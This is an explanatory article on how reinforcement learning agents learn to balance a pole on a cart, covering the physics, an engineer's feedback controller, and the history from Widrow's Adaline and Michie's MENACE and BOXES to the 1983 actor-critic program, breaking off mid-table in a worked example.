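# Reinforcement learning by trial and error: how an agent learns to balance a pole without being told how

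## The cart, the pole and the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designer decides what earns a reward, but the program has to learn how to earn it.

Pole balancing is one of the oldest test problems in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a small cart that runs along a short straight track. No motor drives the hinge, so the pole can only be kept up by moving the cart beneath it, much as a person balances a broomstick on an open palm. Control engineers call the apparatus an inverted pendulum and use it to teach feedback. Kent Lundberg, in MIT's *The Inverted Pendulum System*, credits the first solution to James Roberge, who described it in his 1960 bachelor's thesis,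 "The Mechanical Seal". Programs that learned the task followed within the decade. The problem is small enough to work through by hand, but a single push can make a fall unavoidable several steps before it happens.

### The apparatus and its equations

Four numbers, together called the state, describe the cart and pole at any moment: the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle θ from vertical, and its angular velocity θ̇. Positions and angles to the right are positive, and angles are in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

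Most experiments run in simulation, and most simulations share one set of values. Charles Anderson, who worked on the task in the 1980s, wrote them into a short C program: a cart of mass M = 1.0, a pole of mass m = 0.1 and half-length l = 0.5, gravity g = 9.8, and a push F of either +10 or −10. The program omits most of the units, but the source code of Myriad, a more recent simulator, gives them as kilograms, metres and newtons, with 0.02 seconds between decisions. The full pole is therefore one metre long. An attempt fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.2094 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track.

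Anderson's program computes the motion in three lines. The first gives an intermediate quantity c, roughly the acceleration the cart would have if the pole were dead weight on top of it:

c = (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / (M + m)

The second gives the angular acceleration of the pole:

θ̈ = (g sin θ − c cos θ) / (l [4/3 − m cos² θ / (M + m)])

The third corrects the cart's acceleration for the reaction of the pole:

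ẍ = c − m l θ̈ cos θ / (M + m)

The numerator of the second line combines gravity, which tips a leaning pole further over, with the cart's acceleration, which throws it the other way. The 4/3 comes from the inertia of a uniform rod swinging about one end, and the term after it accounts for the cart being free to recoil. These equations leave out friction, though Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole* includes friction at the hinge and on the track among the problem's parameters.

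Suppose the cart is at rest with the pole exactly upright, and the agent pushes it right. All the velocities and angles are zero, so c = 10 / 1.1 = 9.09. The pole's angular acceleration is −9.09 / (0.5 × (1.333 − 0.091)), or about −14.6 rad/s². The cart's acceleration is 9.09 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 14.6) / 1.1, or about 9.76 m/s². Gravity has no effect on the motion yet. The cart accelerates out from under the pole, and the pole starts to fall to the left.

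To advance time, the program multiplies each rate of change by 0.02 and adds the result to the old value, a procedure known as Euler's method. After one step the cart's velocity is 0.195 m/s and the pole's angular velocity is −0.293 rad/s. The position and the angle are still zero, because the program updates them using the old velocities, which were zero. The pole first leaves the vertical at the second step, by a third of a degree.

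If the agent keeps pushing right, the pole passes 12 degrees at the ninth step, 0.18 seconds after the start, when the cart has travelled about 14 centimetres. Even at 12 degrees, a push turns the pole more than four times as hard as gravity does (about 14.3 rad/s² against 3.3), so the agent has enough force to right it. Balancing is difficult because the agent must push left or right at full strength at every step, with no option to push gently or do nothing, and because the pushes that right the pole also move the cart along a track of limited length.

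### State, action and reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce every problem of this kind to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. The agent is the program that chooses and learns. At each time step it receives the state and picks an action, here a push to the left or to the right. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the loop starts again. This section uses the simplest reward for the task, +1 for every step. Other rewards would set subtly different goals.

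Written as such a sequence, the worked example begins: state (0, 0, 0, 0), push right, reward +1, state (0, 0.195, 0, −0.293).

The environment includes more than the cart and the track. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors and the computation of the reward. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent could know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to change the rule.

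The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The velocities are needed because a pole leaning three degrees to the right may be falling or swinging back up, and the two cases call for different pushes. With them included, the current state and the next push determine what happens next, regardless of earlier history. Mathematicians call this the Markov property. Most learning methods assume it because it lets a program store an estimate of how good each state is without storing how it got there.

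The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always push right" is an example of a bad policy. A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, such as pushing right with probability 0.7 when the pole leans slightly right.

An episode is one attempt, from the start until failure or a time limit. The version most people now use is the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, part of a free library of test environments. In it, each of the four state variables starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole or the cart passes its limit, or after 500 steps, which is ten seconds of simulated time.

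### Return, discounting and value

The agent's aim is to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible over the whole episode, and the next reward by itself matters little. The return at time t, written G, is the sum of the rewards that follow:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + R_{t+3} + …

With +1 per step, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up. The Farama version also counts the step on which the pole fails, so the "always push right" policy, started upright and at rest, earns 9. A perfect episode in that version earns 500.

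Without a time limit, an agent that never dropped the pole would have an infinite return, and so would one that dropped it once and then balanced for ever after a fresh start. The sums would give no ground for preferring either. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

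Many learning rules are based on the second form, in which the return now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from there on. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives another reason for discounting, which is that outcomes become less certain as the delay grows.

If the pole will stay up for K more steps, the discounted return is (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ), which never exceeds 1 / (1 − γ). γ therefore determines how far ahead a fall still matters. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10. A fall after 50 steps gives 9.95 and a fall after 500 gives 10.00, a difference that a learner working from noisy estimates could hardly detect. At γ = 0.99 the same two falls give 39.5 and 99.3. Keeping the pole up longer increases the return in both settings, but with the smaller γ anything much beyond the next half-second barely affects it.

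A return belongs to one episode, after the fact. A value function gives the return to expect in advance, from a state s, if the agent follows policy π from then on:

v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s]

where E_π stands for the average over everything that could happen under that policy. A close relative, the action-value function q_π(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a first and following π afterwards.

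The bad policy π, "always push right", is a useful example because nothing in it is random and its values are simple counts. Without discounting, the upright state at rest has a value of 9, and so does pushing right first from that state. If the agent instead pushes left once and then follows π, the first push to the right cancels the velocities but leaves the pole leaning slightly right. The pole then takes ten more pushes to fall past its limit on the left, for a total of 12. An agent that knew these two values could improve on π without knowing any physics.

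The advantage of the left push depends on the policy as much as on the pole. If the controller treated left and right as mirror images, the two first pushes would have the same value. Values change whenever the policy changes, so a learner that uses them to improve its policy has to keep re-estimating them.

### The engineer's controller

Someone who knows the equations can balance the pole without a learning algorithm. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the usual procedure. The designer first linearizes the equations about the upright position, which for small angles means replacing sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1. The designer then checks that the force on the cart can influence all the state variables, and finally computes a linear feedback rule using a method called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Textbooks still teach this kind of linear control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*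 (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers it alongside reinforcement learning.

The result is a weighted sum of the four state variables. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) gives the weights for a cart-pole with a slightly different pole:

u = x + 2.41 ẋ + 34.36 θ + 10.70 θ̇

In that work, u is a force of any strength. If the push has a fixed strength, it can go right when u is positive and left when u is negative. Here is that rule applied to the worked example, with a push to the right to break the initial tie.

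| Step | x (m) | ẋ (m/s) | θ (rad) | θ̇ (rad/s) | Weighted sum | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0.195 | 0 | −0.293 | −2.66 | left |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0 | −0.006 | 0 | −0.20 | left |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.195 | −0.006 | 0.291 | 2.44 | right |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.04 | left |

Four pushes bring the system back almost exactly to where it began. Balancing with full-strength pushes means constantly jittering like this, and the pushes average out to a gentler force.

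The weight on the angle is the largest. When the pole leans right, it pushes the cart right to get underneath the pole. The weight on angular velocity slows the pole's swing. Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is already swinging back at 0.2 rad/s. The two terms are 1.72 and −2.14, so the rule pushes left, even though the pole leans right, to keep it from swinging past vertical and falling to the left.

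The weights on the cart's position and velocity are both positive, which looks wrong at first sight. If the cart stands still a metre to the left of centre with the pole upright, the sum is −1, and the rule pushes the cart left, further from the centre.

To return to the centre from the left, the cart must first jerk left so that the pole leans right. It can then move right, towards the centre, to keep up with the falling pole. If it drove right from the start, the pole would fall to the left and the cart would have to go back for it. Lundberg compares this to moving a ruler balanced on the hand, where one first moves the hand sharply left to carry the ruler right. With these weights, the sum for a cart one metre left of centre is zero when the pole leans about 1.7 degrees to the right. This lean shrinks as the cart nears the centre.

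The pole's lean also has to be temporary, because holding the pole at any angle but vertical would mean accelerating the cart forever, according to a University of Utah laboratory exercise. Hoagg and Bernstein (2007) describe the general case as initial undershoot, in which a system's response starts in the direction opposite to where it will settle. No controller can avoid it here, because it results from the mechanics of the cart and pole.

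The engineer, too, states a goal before finding a method. The weights above, including 34.36, were calculated to minimise the sum over time of the squares of the four state variables and the force. The engineer calculates the method from the equations, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have.

### What the agent receives and what it lacks

A learning agent can use a rule of the same form. *Cartpole*, an exercise for newcomers from the AI company OpenAI, suggests starting with a linear model that has only four parameters and letting the sign of the weighted sum choose the push. The designer fixes the form, and the learning consists in finding four numbers. To find them the agent has:

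- the four state variables at every step, as bare numbers
- two actions, which the Farama version labels 0 and 1
- a reward of +1 after each action
- a signal that the episode has ended, followed by a fresh start
- as many episodes as the designer allows

It does not have:

- the equations of motion, or the masses, lengths and forces in them
- the meaning of the four numbers, or which of the two labels means "left"
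- the limits of 12 degrees and 2.4 metres
- the correct push in any state
- any advice on method, such as getting under the pole or setting off the wrong way

In practice, some of the information on the second list reaches the learner indirectly. Anderson's program, for example, rescales the position and the angle by their permitted ranges before passing them to the learner, so the inputs reflect the limits. But the learner still doesn't get the equations or the correct pushes, and engineers had a practical reason to leave them out. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, a report for the US Air Force, studied pole balancing because they wanted controllers for physical systems whose dynamics nobody had worked out. One of the two basic assumptions of their design was that there was no mathematical model.

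According to Sutton and Barto, the designer uses the reward to communicate to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They think any knowledge the designer has about how to achieve the goal belongs in the policy or the value estimates the agent starts with.

### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, the program trains on examples labeled with the right answer. For the pole, an example would pair the state (0, 0.195, 0, −0.293) with the answer "left". The engineer's rule or a person with a steady hand could produce thousands of these examples. A program that fitted them well would balance the pole about as well as the rule or person that produced them. Santana calls this imitation learning when the examples come from an expert's demonstrations.

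Politis and Licata described the two arrangements as learning with a teacher and learning with a critic. A teacher must already know the answers, and they argued that in most engineering systems this takes more information than anyone has. A critic only needs to observe whether things are going in the right direction.

The critic provides much less information. In the state just given, the agent earns +1 whether it pushes left or right. The episode of unbroken pushes to the right yields nine identical rewards and then stops, and no single reward marks a mistake. The equations show that the mistake was the sixth push. After five pushes to the right, a run of pushes to the left still halts the fall, at a lean of about nine degrees. After six, the pole passes 12 degrees at the eleventh step even if every later push goes left. The sixth push came three steps before the failure and earned the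 same +1 as the others. Working out which earlier actions deserve the blame or credit for a later result is called the problem of credit assignment.

Unlike a supervised learner, the agent also has to try actions that its policy doesn't favor. It can learn that a left push at the start is worth 12 steps and not 9 only by pushing left at some point when its policy favors right. Researchers call this exploration. Its drawback is that most departures from a half-decent policy make the pole fall sooner.

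## 1960 to 1968: from copying a controller to learning from failures

The first machines that learned to balance a pole had a teacher. In 1960, P. E. K. Donaldson of the Physiological Laboratory in Cambridge described one that sensed the movements of a controller already able to do the task, and adjusted itself until its own movements matched. He called the technique error decorrelation. Suppose the machine's output is a weighted sum of signals such as the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the teacher's output exceeds the machine's whenever one of the signals is large, the weight on that signal is too small, and the machine raises it. Learning ends when the gap between the two outputs no longer correlates with any signal.

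In a follow-up, Donaldson (1964) applied the method to a human operator performing a balancing task. A time delay and a three-term controller, which responds to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, represented the operator fairly well. The delay shows a drawback of copying, because a machine that imitated this operator perfectly would also react late, even if it could react sooner.

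In 1964, Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith at Stanford taught a device called Adaline (short for "adaptive linear threshold element") to balance a pole. Like the engineer's rule for full-strength pushes, Adaline outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum. Widrow (1964) explained in *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control* that once the state of the system is represented as a pattern, learning to make control decisions becomes learning to classify patterns.

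The learning rule, which Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960, changes every weight a little after each example:

w_i ← w_i + α (d − s) x_i

Here x_i is an input, w_i its weight, s the weighted sum, d the teacher's answer (+1 or −1) and α a small constant. If three inputs are 1, −1 and 1 and all the weights are 0.2, the sum is 0.2 and the device pushes right. If the teacher pushes left, the error d − s is −1.2. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.08, 0.32 and 0.08, the sum becomes −0.16, and the device pushes left in that state. The changes average out to zero when the error is uncorrelated with every input, and Donaldson's machine settled under the same condition.

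Widrow later wrote about the machine in a 1987 paper, which *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists as "The Original Adaptive Neural Net Broom-Balancer". In 1988, he and Viral Tolat replaced the measured state with two coarse pictures of the pole, 5 by 11 pixels each and taken a tenth of a second apart. They used two because a single picture doesn't show velocity. A teacher still supplied the direction of the push for each of the 4,225 pairs used in training.

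In *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, Gaines and Quarmby (1968) say it is fairly simple to analyse whether such a device will settle on good weights when it has a teacher. They explain that a device without a teacher has to learn how its environment behaves while also controlling it. Its feedback is also "relative and global", meaning that it only compares performance with what went before and covers the performance as a whole.

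### The matchbox machine

Donald Michie, a British researcher, had by then built a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) from feedback of this kind. Barto, in a 2019 article, mentions earlier trial-and-error machines: Claude Shannon's maze-running device and two neural networks of 1954, one that Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated on a digital computer and one in Marvin Minsky's doctoral dissertation. Michie's machine is the one that led to the pole-balancing program.

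Michie had no computer at hand, so he built his machine from matchboxes and called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), he counted 287 essentially different positions that the opening player could meet, treating rotations and reflections as one. (Other accounts give 288 or 304 boxes.) Each position had its own box, with a drawing of it on the front and coloured beads inside. Each colour stood for a move. To find the machine's move, the operator took the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front decided the move.

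The machine learned only after each game ended. If it had lost, the operator removed the chosen bead from every box used in that game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. The machine therefore became less likely to repeat moves from lost games and more likely to repeat moves from won games, although no one judged individual moves.

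Michie had to decide how to divide the credit among the three or four moves of a game. Drawing on common sense and observations of animals, he thought the latest choices should change most, because the more recent a choice, "the greater its probable share of responsibility for the outcome". He achieved this by putting fewer beads in the boxes for later moves. At the start, the box for the opening move held four beads of each colour, the boxes for the machine's second and third moves held three and two, and those for its fourth move held one.

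The opening box held twelve beads, four of each colour, with one colour each for a corner, a side and the centre. The chance of a corner opening therefore began at 4 in 12 (33%). One win with it raised the chance to 7 in 15 (47%), and one loss lowered it to 3 in 11 (27%). A fourth-move box with three squares free held only three beads, one for each square. A win there raised the chance of the chosen move from 33% to 67%, while a loss removed its only bead, so the machine would never play that move in that position again.

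Michie then had a Ferranti Pegasus 2 computer programmed to play both sides, at about a game a second. The program stored the odds of each move and used a multiplier to raise them after a win or lower them after a loss, with a stronger effect on moves near the end of the game. With a multiplier of 2, for example, odds of 2 to 3 would become 4 to 3 after a win, raising the move's probability from 40% to 57%. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. In two runs, one side learned against an opponent that moved at random, and it did not reach faultless play in either. Michie blamed reinforcements that were too strong, saying the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never entirely got rid of them.

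He also changed how the program evaluated results. He thought it obvious that a draw deserves a reward when the program usually loses and a punishment when it usually wins. The revised program kept a weighted average μ of past outcomes, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a defeat as −1, and giving recent games more weight. If M was the old multiplier for a winning move and V the value of the latest outcome, the new multiplier was M^(V − μ). With M = 2, a draw multiplied the odds by 1.41 when the average was −0.5, and by 0.71 when it was +0.5. The program that balanced the pole also gave recent results more weight and judged them against a standard that changed with experience.

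### From positions to boxes

Michie's method works only if the learner meets few enough situations to list. Noughts and crosses is already divided into positions, but a cart and pole move continuously, and their exact state may never occur twice. In *BOXES: An Experiment in Adaptive Control* (1968), Michie and Roger Chambers therefore divided the range of each state variable into a few intervals and called each combination of intervals a "box".

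They posed the task as a black-box problem, in which the controller has no information about the inner workings of the system it controls. The program received only the system's state and a failure signal, and sent back one of two signals, left or right. No part of the program depended on the system being a cart and a pole.

The designers did supply the boxes. Larsson (1993), in *Adaptation and Learning*, an essay from the automatic control department at Lund, describes the division:

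- position: five intervals, of which the three in the middle were equal in size
- angle: five intervals, with a small one around the vertical
- cart velocity: three intervals, with a narrow one around zero
- angular velocity: three intervals, also with a narrow one around zero

This gives 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes. Each box had one setting, left or right, and the program pushed that way whenever the system was in that box. A policy was a list of 225 settings, and there are about 5 × 10^67 such lists. The program started with a random policy.

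All the states in one box get the same push, even if they need different ones. The next box also depends on where the system is within the current box, which the program doesn't record. The sequence of boxes therefore lacks the Markov property, although the underlying motion has it. More, smaller boxes would reduce these problems, but the system would enter each one less often, so the program would take longer to learn which push to use there.

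Michie and Chambers ran the system in simulation, where it made 20 decisions a second. According to Larsson, they made the task easier by choosing convenient masses and lengths and by adding a weak spring that pulled the pole towards upright.

### Life, usage and target

The program rated a decision by how long the system lasted afterwards. A box could not learn from wins and losses as a matchbox did, because every episode ended in failure unless someone stopped it.

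For this purpose each box kept four totals. "Left life" was the total survival time that had followed entries to the box while its setting was left, and "left usage" was the number of those entries. "Right life" and "right usage" recorded the same for right. During an episode the program changed none of the settings. It only noted when the system entered each box. At the failure, it updated the totals. For a box with its setting at left:

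left life ← 0.99 × left life + Σ (T − t_i)

left usage ← 0.99 × left usage + N

right life ← 0.99 × right life

right usage ← 0.99 × right usage

T is the time step of the failure, the t_i are the time steps at which the system entered the box, and N is the number of entries. The sum equals N × T minus the sum of the entry times, so a program can calculate it from a count of entries and a running total of entry times for each box. *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, uses this shortcut.

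The decay of 0.99 halves the weight of an entry after 69 further episodes. Old evidence has to fade because the survival time after a left push in one box depends on the settings of the other 224. Evidence gathered while most of those settings were still random is a poor guide to how well pushing left will work once they have improved.

Two further totals covered the whole task:

global life ← 0.99 × global life + T

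global usage ← 0.99 × global usage + 1

Dividing the first by the second gives the average length of recent episodes. In Larsson's account, this average serves as the target, the level of performance against which the program compares each action. The program then gives each action in each box a value:

value = (life + K × target) / (usage + K), with K = 20

The action with the higher value becomes the box's setting for the next episode.

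Suppose a box has its setting at left, with a left life of 212 over a usage of 7.07 and a right life of 91 over 3.03. An episode fails at step 120, after the system has entered this box at steps 20, 50 and 100. The survival times are 100, 70 and 20, or 190 in all. After rounding, the update gives left a life of 400 over 10 uses, and right a life of 90 over 3. If the target is 50, the values are:

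| Action | Life | Usage | Plain average | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 10 | 40 | (400 + 1000) / 30 | 46.7 |
| Right | 90 | 3 | 30 | (90 + 1000) / 23 | 47.4 |

Left has the better record, but the program switches the box to right.

BOXES explores because its formula in effect gives each action 20 imaginary uses, each lasting exactly as long as the target. Right has only three real uses, so its value stays close to 50. Left has ten, which pull its value further down. An action with few real uses therefore keeps a value near the target until the program has tried it more often.

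If right is as poor as it looks, the program soon stops choosing it. Suppose the next episode enters the box three times and survives for an average of 30 steps after each entry. The value of right falls to 45.4 while the value of left barely changes, so the program switches back to left.

Without the imaginary uses, the box would have kept its setting at left. Right's average would have stayed at 30 after only three uses, however unlucky they were. The decay wouldn't have changed this, because it shrinks the life and the usage of a neglected action in the same proportion and so leaves the average the same. With the imaginary uses, the value of a neglected action drifts back towards the target as its real record fades, so an action that failed early on can get another chance. If the program didn't choose right for 100 episodes and the target stayed at 50, right's value would rise from 47.4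 to about 49.

The target works as encouragement only if it is usually higher than the survival times recorded in the boxes. It should be, partly because it measures whole episodes, while a box's survival times are counted only from entry into that box. The target also rises as the program improves, like the moving standard in Michie's game program.

### The two-armed bandit

Michie and Chambers linked the choice in each box to a problem from probability theory, the two-armed bandit. A gambler has two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a limited number of plays. Playing the machine with the better record brings in the most money now, but only playing the other one can reveal whether it is better. Larsson describes how the mathematician Richard Bellman treated a version of the problem in 1961 in which the gambler doesn't know the winning probability of one machine. Bellman's method,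 dynamic programming, works backwards from the last play to find the best choice at every stage.

For example, a gambler might know that one machine wins 60% of the time but have never tried the other. The gambler considers every winning probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the other machine, so the best estimate is 50%. A single win would raise the estimate to 67%, and a single loss would lower it to 33%. The table gives the expected number of wins if the gambler stays with the known machine, and if the gambler tries the unknown one first and then makes the best choice at each play.

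| Plays left | Known machine only | Unknown machine first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With four plays left, the gambler does better by starting with the machine that looks worse. The first play gives up a tenth of a win on average, but if it goes well, the gambler can use the discovery in the three remaining plays.

Choosing between left and right in one box is a similar problem, but harder. A slot machine's odds stay the same, while the result of a left push changes whenever the program alters the settings of other boxes. The program also tests settings in all 225 boxes at once, so a short episode may be due to a trial in another box. Dynamic programming would be infeasible for the whole problem. The target and its weight of 20 are a rule of thumb that gives up some survival time now for information, and this trade-off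 is not guaranteed to be the best one.

Larsson describes the same dilemma in terms of control engineering. An adaptive controller, which adjusts itself to the system it controls, can learn only if its signals disturb the system enough to show how it responds, so it would learn little from a perfectly steady pole. Engineers call this requirement persistent excitation.

### Blame after a failure

BOXES handles credit assignment by averaging. The opening example, in which nine pushes to the right bring the pole down, shows how this works and why it takes so long. The sixth push makes the fall unavoidable. If each push came from a different box, the survival times would run from nine steps for the first push down to one for the last. The sixth push would score four, and the three after it would score lower, although by then nothing could have saved the pole.

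In the boxes just before the failure, the pole soon falls with either setting, so the two averages stay close over many episodes. In the box of the sixth push, a left setting sometimes leads to a long survival and a right setting never does. This difference appears in the averages only after the program has tried both settings and the settings in other boxes are good enough to keep the pole up after a good decision.

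### The four test runs

Michie and Chambers reported four test runs, each with hundreds of episodes. Larsson writes that after about 300 episodes, the program could often balance the pole for 20 to 40 seconds, or 400 to 800 decisions. One run never averaged more than about 15 seconds, while another averaged 300 seconds after 600 episodes.

The longest episode lasted more than 72,000 decisions, or an hour of control. The program updated its totals only after a failure, so it learned nothing during that hour, and a fixed list of 225 settings kept the pole up throughout. This shows that the boxes were fine enough for good control of the simulated system and that trial and error could find a suitable list. However, the averages suggest that the program did not find such lists reliably.

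The authors presented BOXES as a general method, with the pole as a test. The approach had begun with noughts and crosses, and the program contained no advice on how to balance anything. They admitted that they had not tuned it, so other values for the decay or for K might have given better results. They also admitted that early decisions could become fixed, much as the noughts and crosses program had drawn conclusions too soon.

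The update rule shows how that can happen despite the target. Suppose that episodes still last about 30 steps, and that one lucky episode enters a new box 20 times, with an average of 500 steps remaining. The box happens to be set to left, so left gets an average of 500. Then 100 ordinary episodes follow, each entering the box twice with 20 steps remaining. Left's average is still about 46, well above the length of a typical episode, so the program has not switched to right. Meanwhile, the settings of the other boxes have adapted to a left push in this one, which may lower right's average when the program does try it.

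Later researchers revised the program. *BOXES*, another page from the University of New South Wales, describes a version that is simpler than the original and learns the task in fewer episodes.

### A control engineer's reading

Larsson compared BOXES with the standard feedback rule that control engineers already had, which can balance this system. He called the program's learning "extremely slow" and its stability low, because it only had to find a coarse version of that rule but took hundreds of episodes and sometimes failed even then.

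Larsson's comparison was with two kinds of adaptive controller. A model-reference system contains a model of how the controlled system should behave, and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference between the model's output and the controlled system's output. A self-tuning regulator estimates the parameters of the system's equations from its inputs and outputs, then calculates a controller from them. Larsson judged that either would settle "after a couple of pole movements".

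Both get a useful error at every moment, whereas BOXES gets one number per episode. They also require far more prior knowledge. Their designer has to know the form of the equations, and the proofs that they work assume, among other things, that the system is close to linear and the noise is small. Larsson acknowledged this, and thought the most important lesson of the comparison was how much useful knowledge an ordinary set of state equations contains, and how hard it is to learn without even knowing the system's structure. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the disadvantage of lacking that knowledge, but it gives little guidance on what to do when nobody has the equations.

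His other objection is harder to answer because it concerns the knowledge that BOXES did have. The division into 225 boxes worked because the simulated cart and pole had convenient dimensions. When Larsson and Bo Bernhardsson studied a physical pendulum in 1989, they found that controlling it took about 24,000 boxes (100 × 40 × 6), more than a hundred times as many as in the simulation, which made learning impractically slow.

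Larsson also saw a trade-off in later programs. Those that learned faster than BOXES relied on more specific knowledge of the pole, which he thought defeated the purpose of the experiment, since anyone with that knowledge could use a standard controller. The more general programs learned more slowly than BOXES. He considered BOXES general enough for many other problems, and Michie and Claude Sammut later used a version of it to control a simulated spacecraft. According to Larsson, Michie had also stressed that the aim of learning was not to outperform standard algorithms.

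## 1983: learning to predict failure

BOXES changed its settings only after the pole fell, so the better it balanced, the less often it learned. A thousand steps of practice gave it a hundred chances to learn when episodes lasted ten steps, but only one when they lasted a thousand. Politis and Licata gave this as the reason its learning slows as it improves.

In 1983, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts published a program that learns to predict failures, which lets it also learn between them. When a push takes the system from a state that has been safe to one that has led to a fall, the program immediately becomes less likely to repeat that push, whether or not the pole goes on to fall.

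### An actor and a critic

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) divided the program into two parts. The "associative search element" chooses the pushes. The "adaptive critic element" learns to predict failure and turns its predictions into feedback for the other part. Researchers now call the two parts the actor and the critic.

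Each part was a single artificial neuron, a device that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The authors were interested in networks of such neurons and argued that a neuron inside a network faces a learning problem at least as hard as this version of pole balancing, because it has no teacher and its output affects the final result only through other neurons.

The designers divided the states into 162 regions, fewer than the 225 boxes of 1968. The reward r was −1 when the pole or the cart passed its limit and 0 at every other step. The input x_i(t) is 1 if the system is in region i at step t, and 0 otherwise. Only one input is 1 at a time, so each weighted sum equals the weight for the current region. After a failure the system is outside every region, so all the inputs are 0.

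The learning rules below come from Politis and Licata, who wrote them out when they built their own version of the program. Some of the constants have different letters here.

### The critic's rules

The critic keeps one weight v_i for each region. Its prediction at step t is:

p(t) = Σ v_i(t) x_i(t)

This prediction is an estimate of the discounted return. If the pole will fall after K more steps, the return is −γ^(K−1). With γ = 0.95, that is −1 for a fall on the next step, −0.63 for a fall after ten steps, −0.08 after 50 and −0.006 after 100, so the most favorable predictions are those closest to zero. Without discounting, every episode that ended in a fall would have a return of −1, however long it lasted, and the agent would have no reason to delay the fall.

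At each step, the critic compares its latest prediction with the one before:

r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1)

Here r(t) is the reward just received, p(t) is the prediction for the region the system is in now, and p(t−1) is the prediction from the previous step. The result, r̂, is the temporal-difference error. The formula is based on the fact that the return at any moment equals the next reward plus the discounted return from there on. Accurate predictions have the same property on average, so their errors average zero. The error is negative when things turn out worse than the critic predicted and positive when they turn out better.

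The critic uses the error to correct its own weights:

v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + β r̂(t) x̄_i(t)

β is a constant that sets the size of the correction. The factor x̄_i is a trace, a fading record of how recently the system was in region i:

x̄_i(t+1) = λ x̄_i(t) + (1 − λ) x_i(t)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the trace fades. With λ = 0.8, one step in a region leaves a trace of 0.2, which falls to 0.16 a step later and then to 0.128. An error therefore changes the prediction for the latest region most, and the predictions for earlier regions less.

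### The actor's rules

The actor also has one weight per region, w_i. It pushes right (y = +1) or left (y = −1):

y(t) = +1 if Σ w_i(t) x_i(t) + n(t) ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

n(t) is random noise. The weights start at zero, so on the first visit to a region the noise alone decides the push. The larger a weight becomes, in either direction, the less often the noise can change the outcome.

The actor's trace, called the eligibility, records which way the agent pushed as well as where:

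e_i(t+1) = λ e_i(t) + (1 − λ) y(t) x_i(t)

It is positive after a push to the right and negative after a push to the left. The actor then changes its weights by the product of the critic's signal and the eligibility, with a constant α for the size of the change:

w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) + α r̂(t) e_i(t)

If r̂ is negative after a push to the right, the weight falls and the agent becomes more likely to push left in that region. If r̂ is negative after a push to the left, the weight rises. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, points out that such feedback evaluates what the learner did without telling it what it should have done. This distinction matters little in pole balancing, because an agent with two actions that learns to avoid one has to take the other. An agent with a hundred possible forces would still have to search among the other 99.

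The noise matters less than you might expect from the rule for y. Only the sign of the sum counts and the weights start at zero, so doubling both α and the noise would leave every push the same. Politis and Licata got the best results in one of their tests with α = 1,000 and a decay of 0.85. With those values, one unpredicted failure changes the last region's weight by 150. The strongest noise they tried had a standard deviation of 1, so it could almost never reverse a push that the agent had learned from a failure. After the first few visits, a region's push changes mainly because feedback has changed the sign of its weight.

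When an episode ends, the traces reset to zero, but the weights v and w carry over to the next episode. An actor can also work without a critic, using r in place of r̂. It then has the same weakness as BOXES, because r is zero until the pole falls.

### Two episodes by hand

Suppose γ = 0.95, λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and α = 1, the noise is very weak, and the system spends one step in each region it enters. In the first episode, the system passes through regions A, B and C. The agent happens to push right every time, and the pole falls as the system leaves C.

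All the predictions are still zero, so r̂ is zero until the fall. At the fall it is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1. The traces divide this error among the three regions:

| Region | Trace at the fall | New prediction | New actor weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.128 | −0.064 | −0.128 |
| B | 0.160 | −0.080 | −0.160 |
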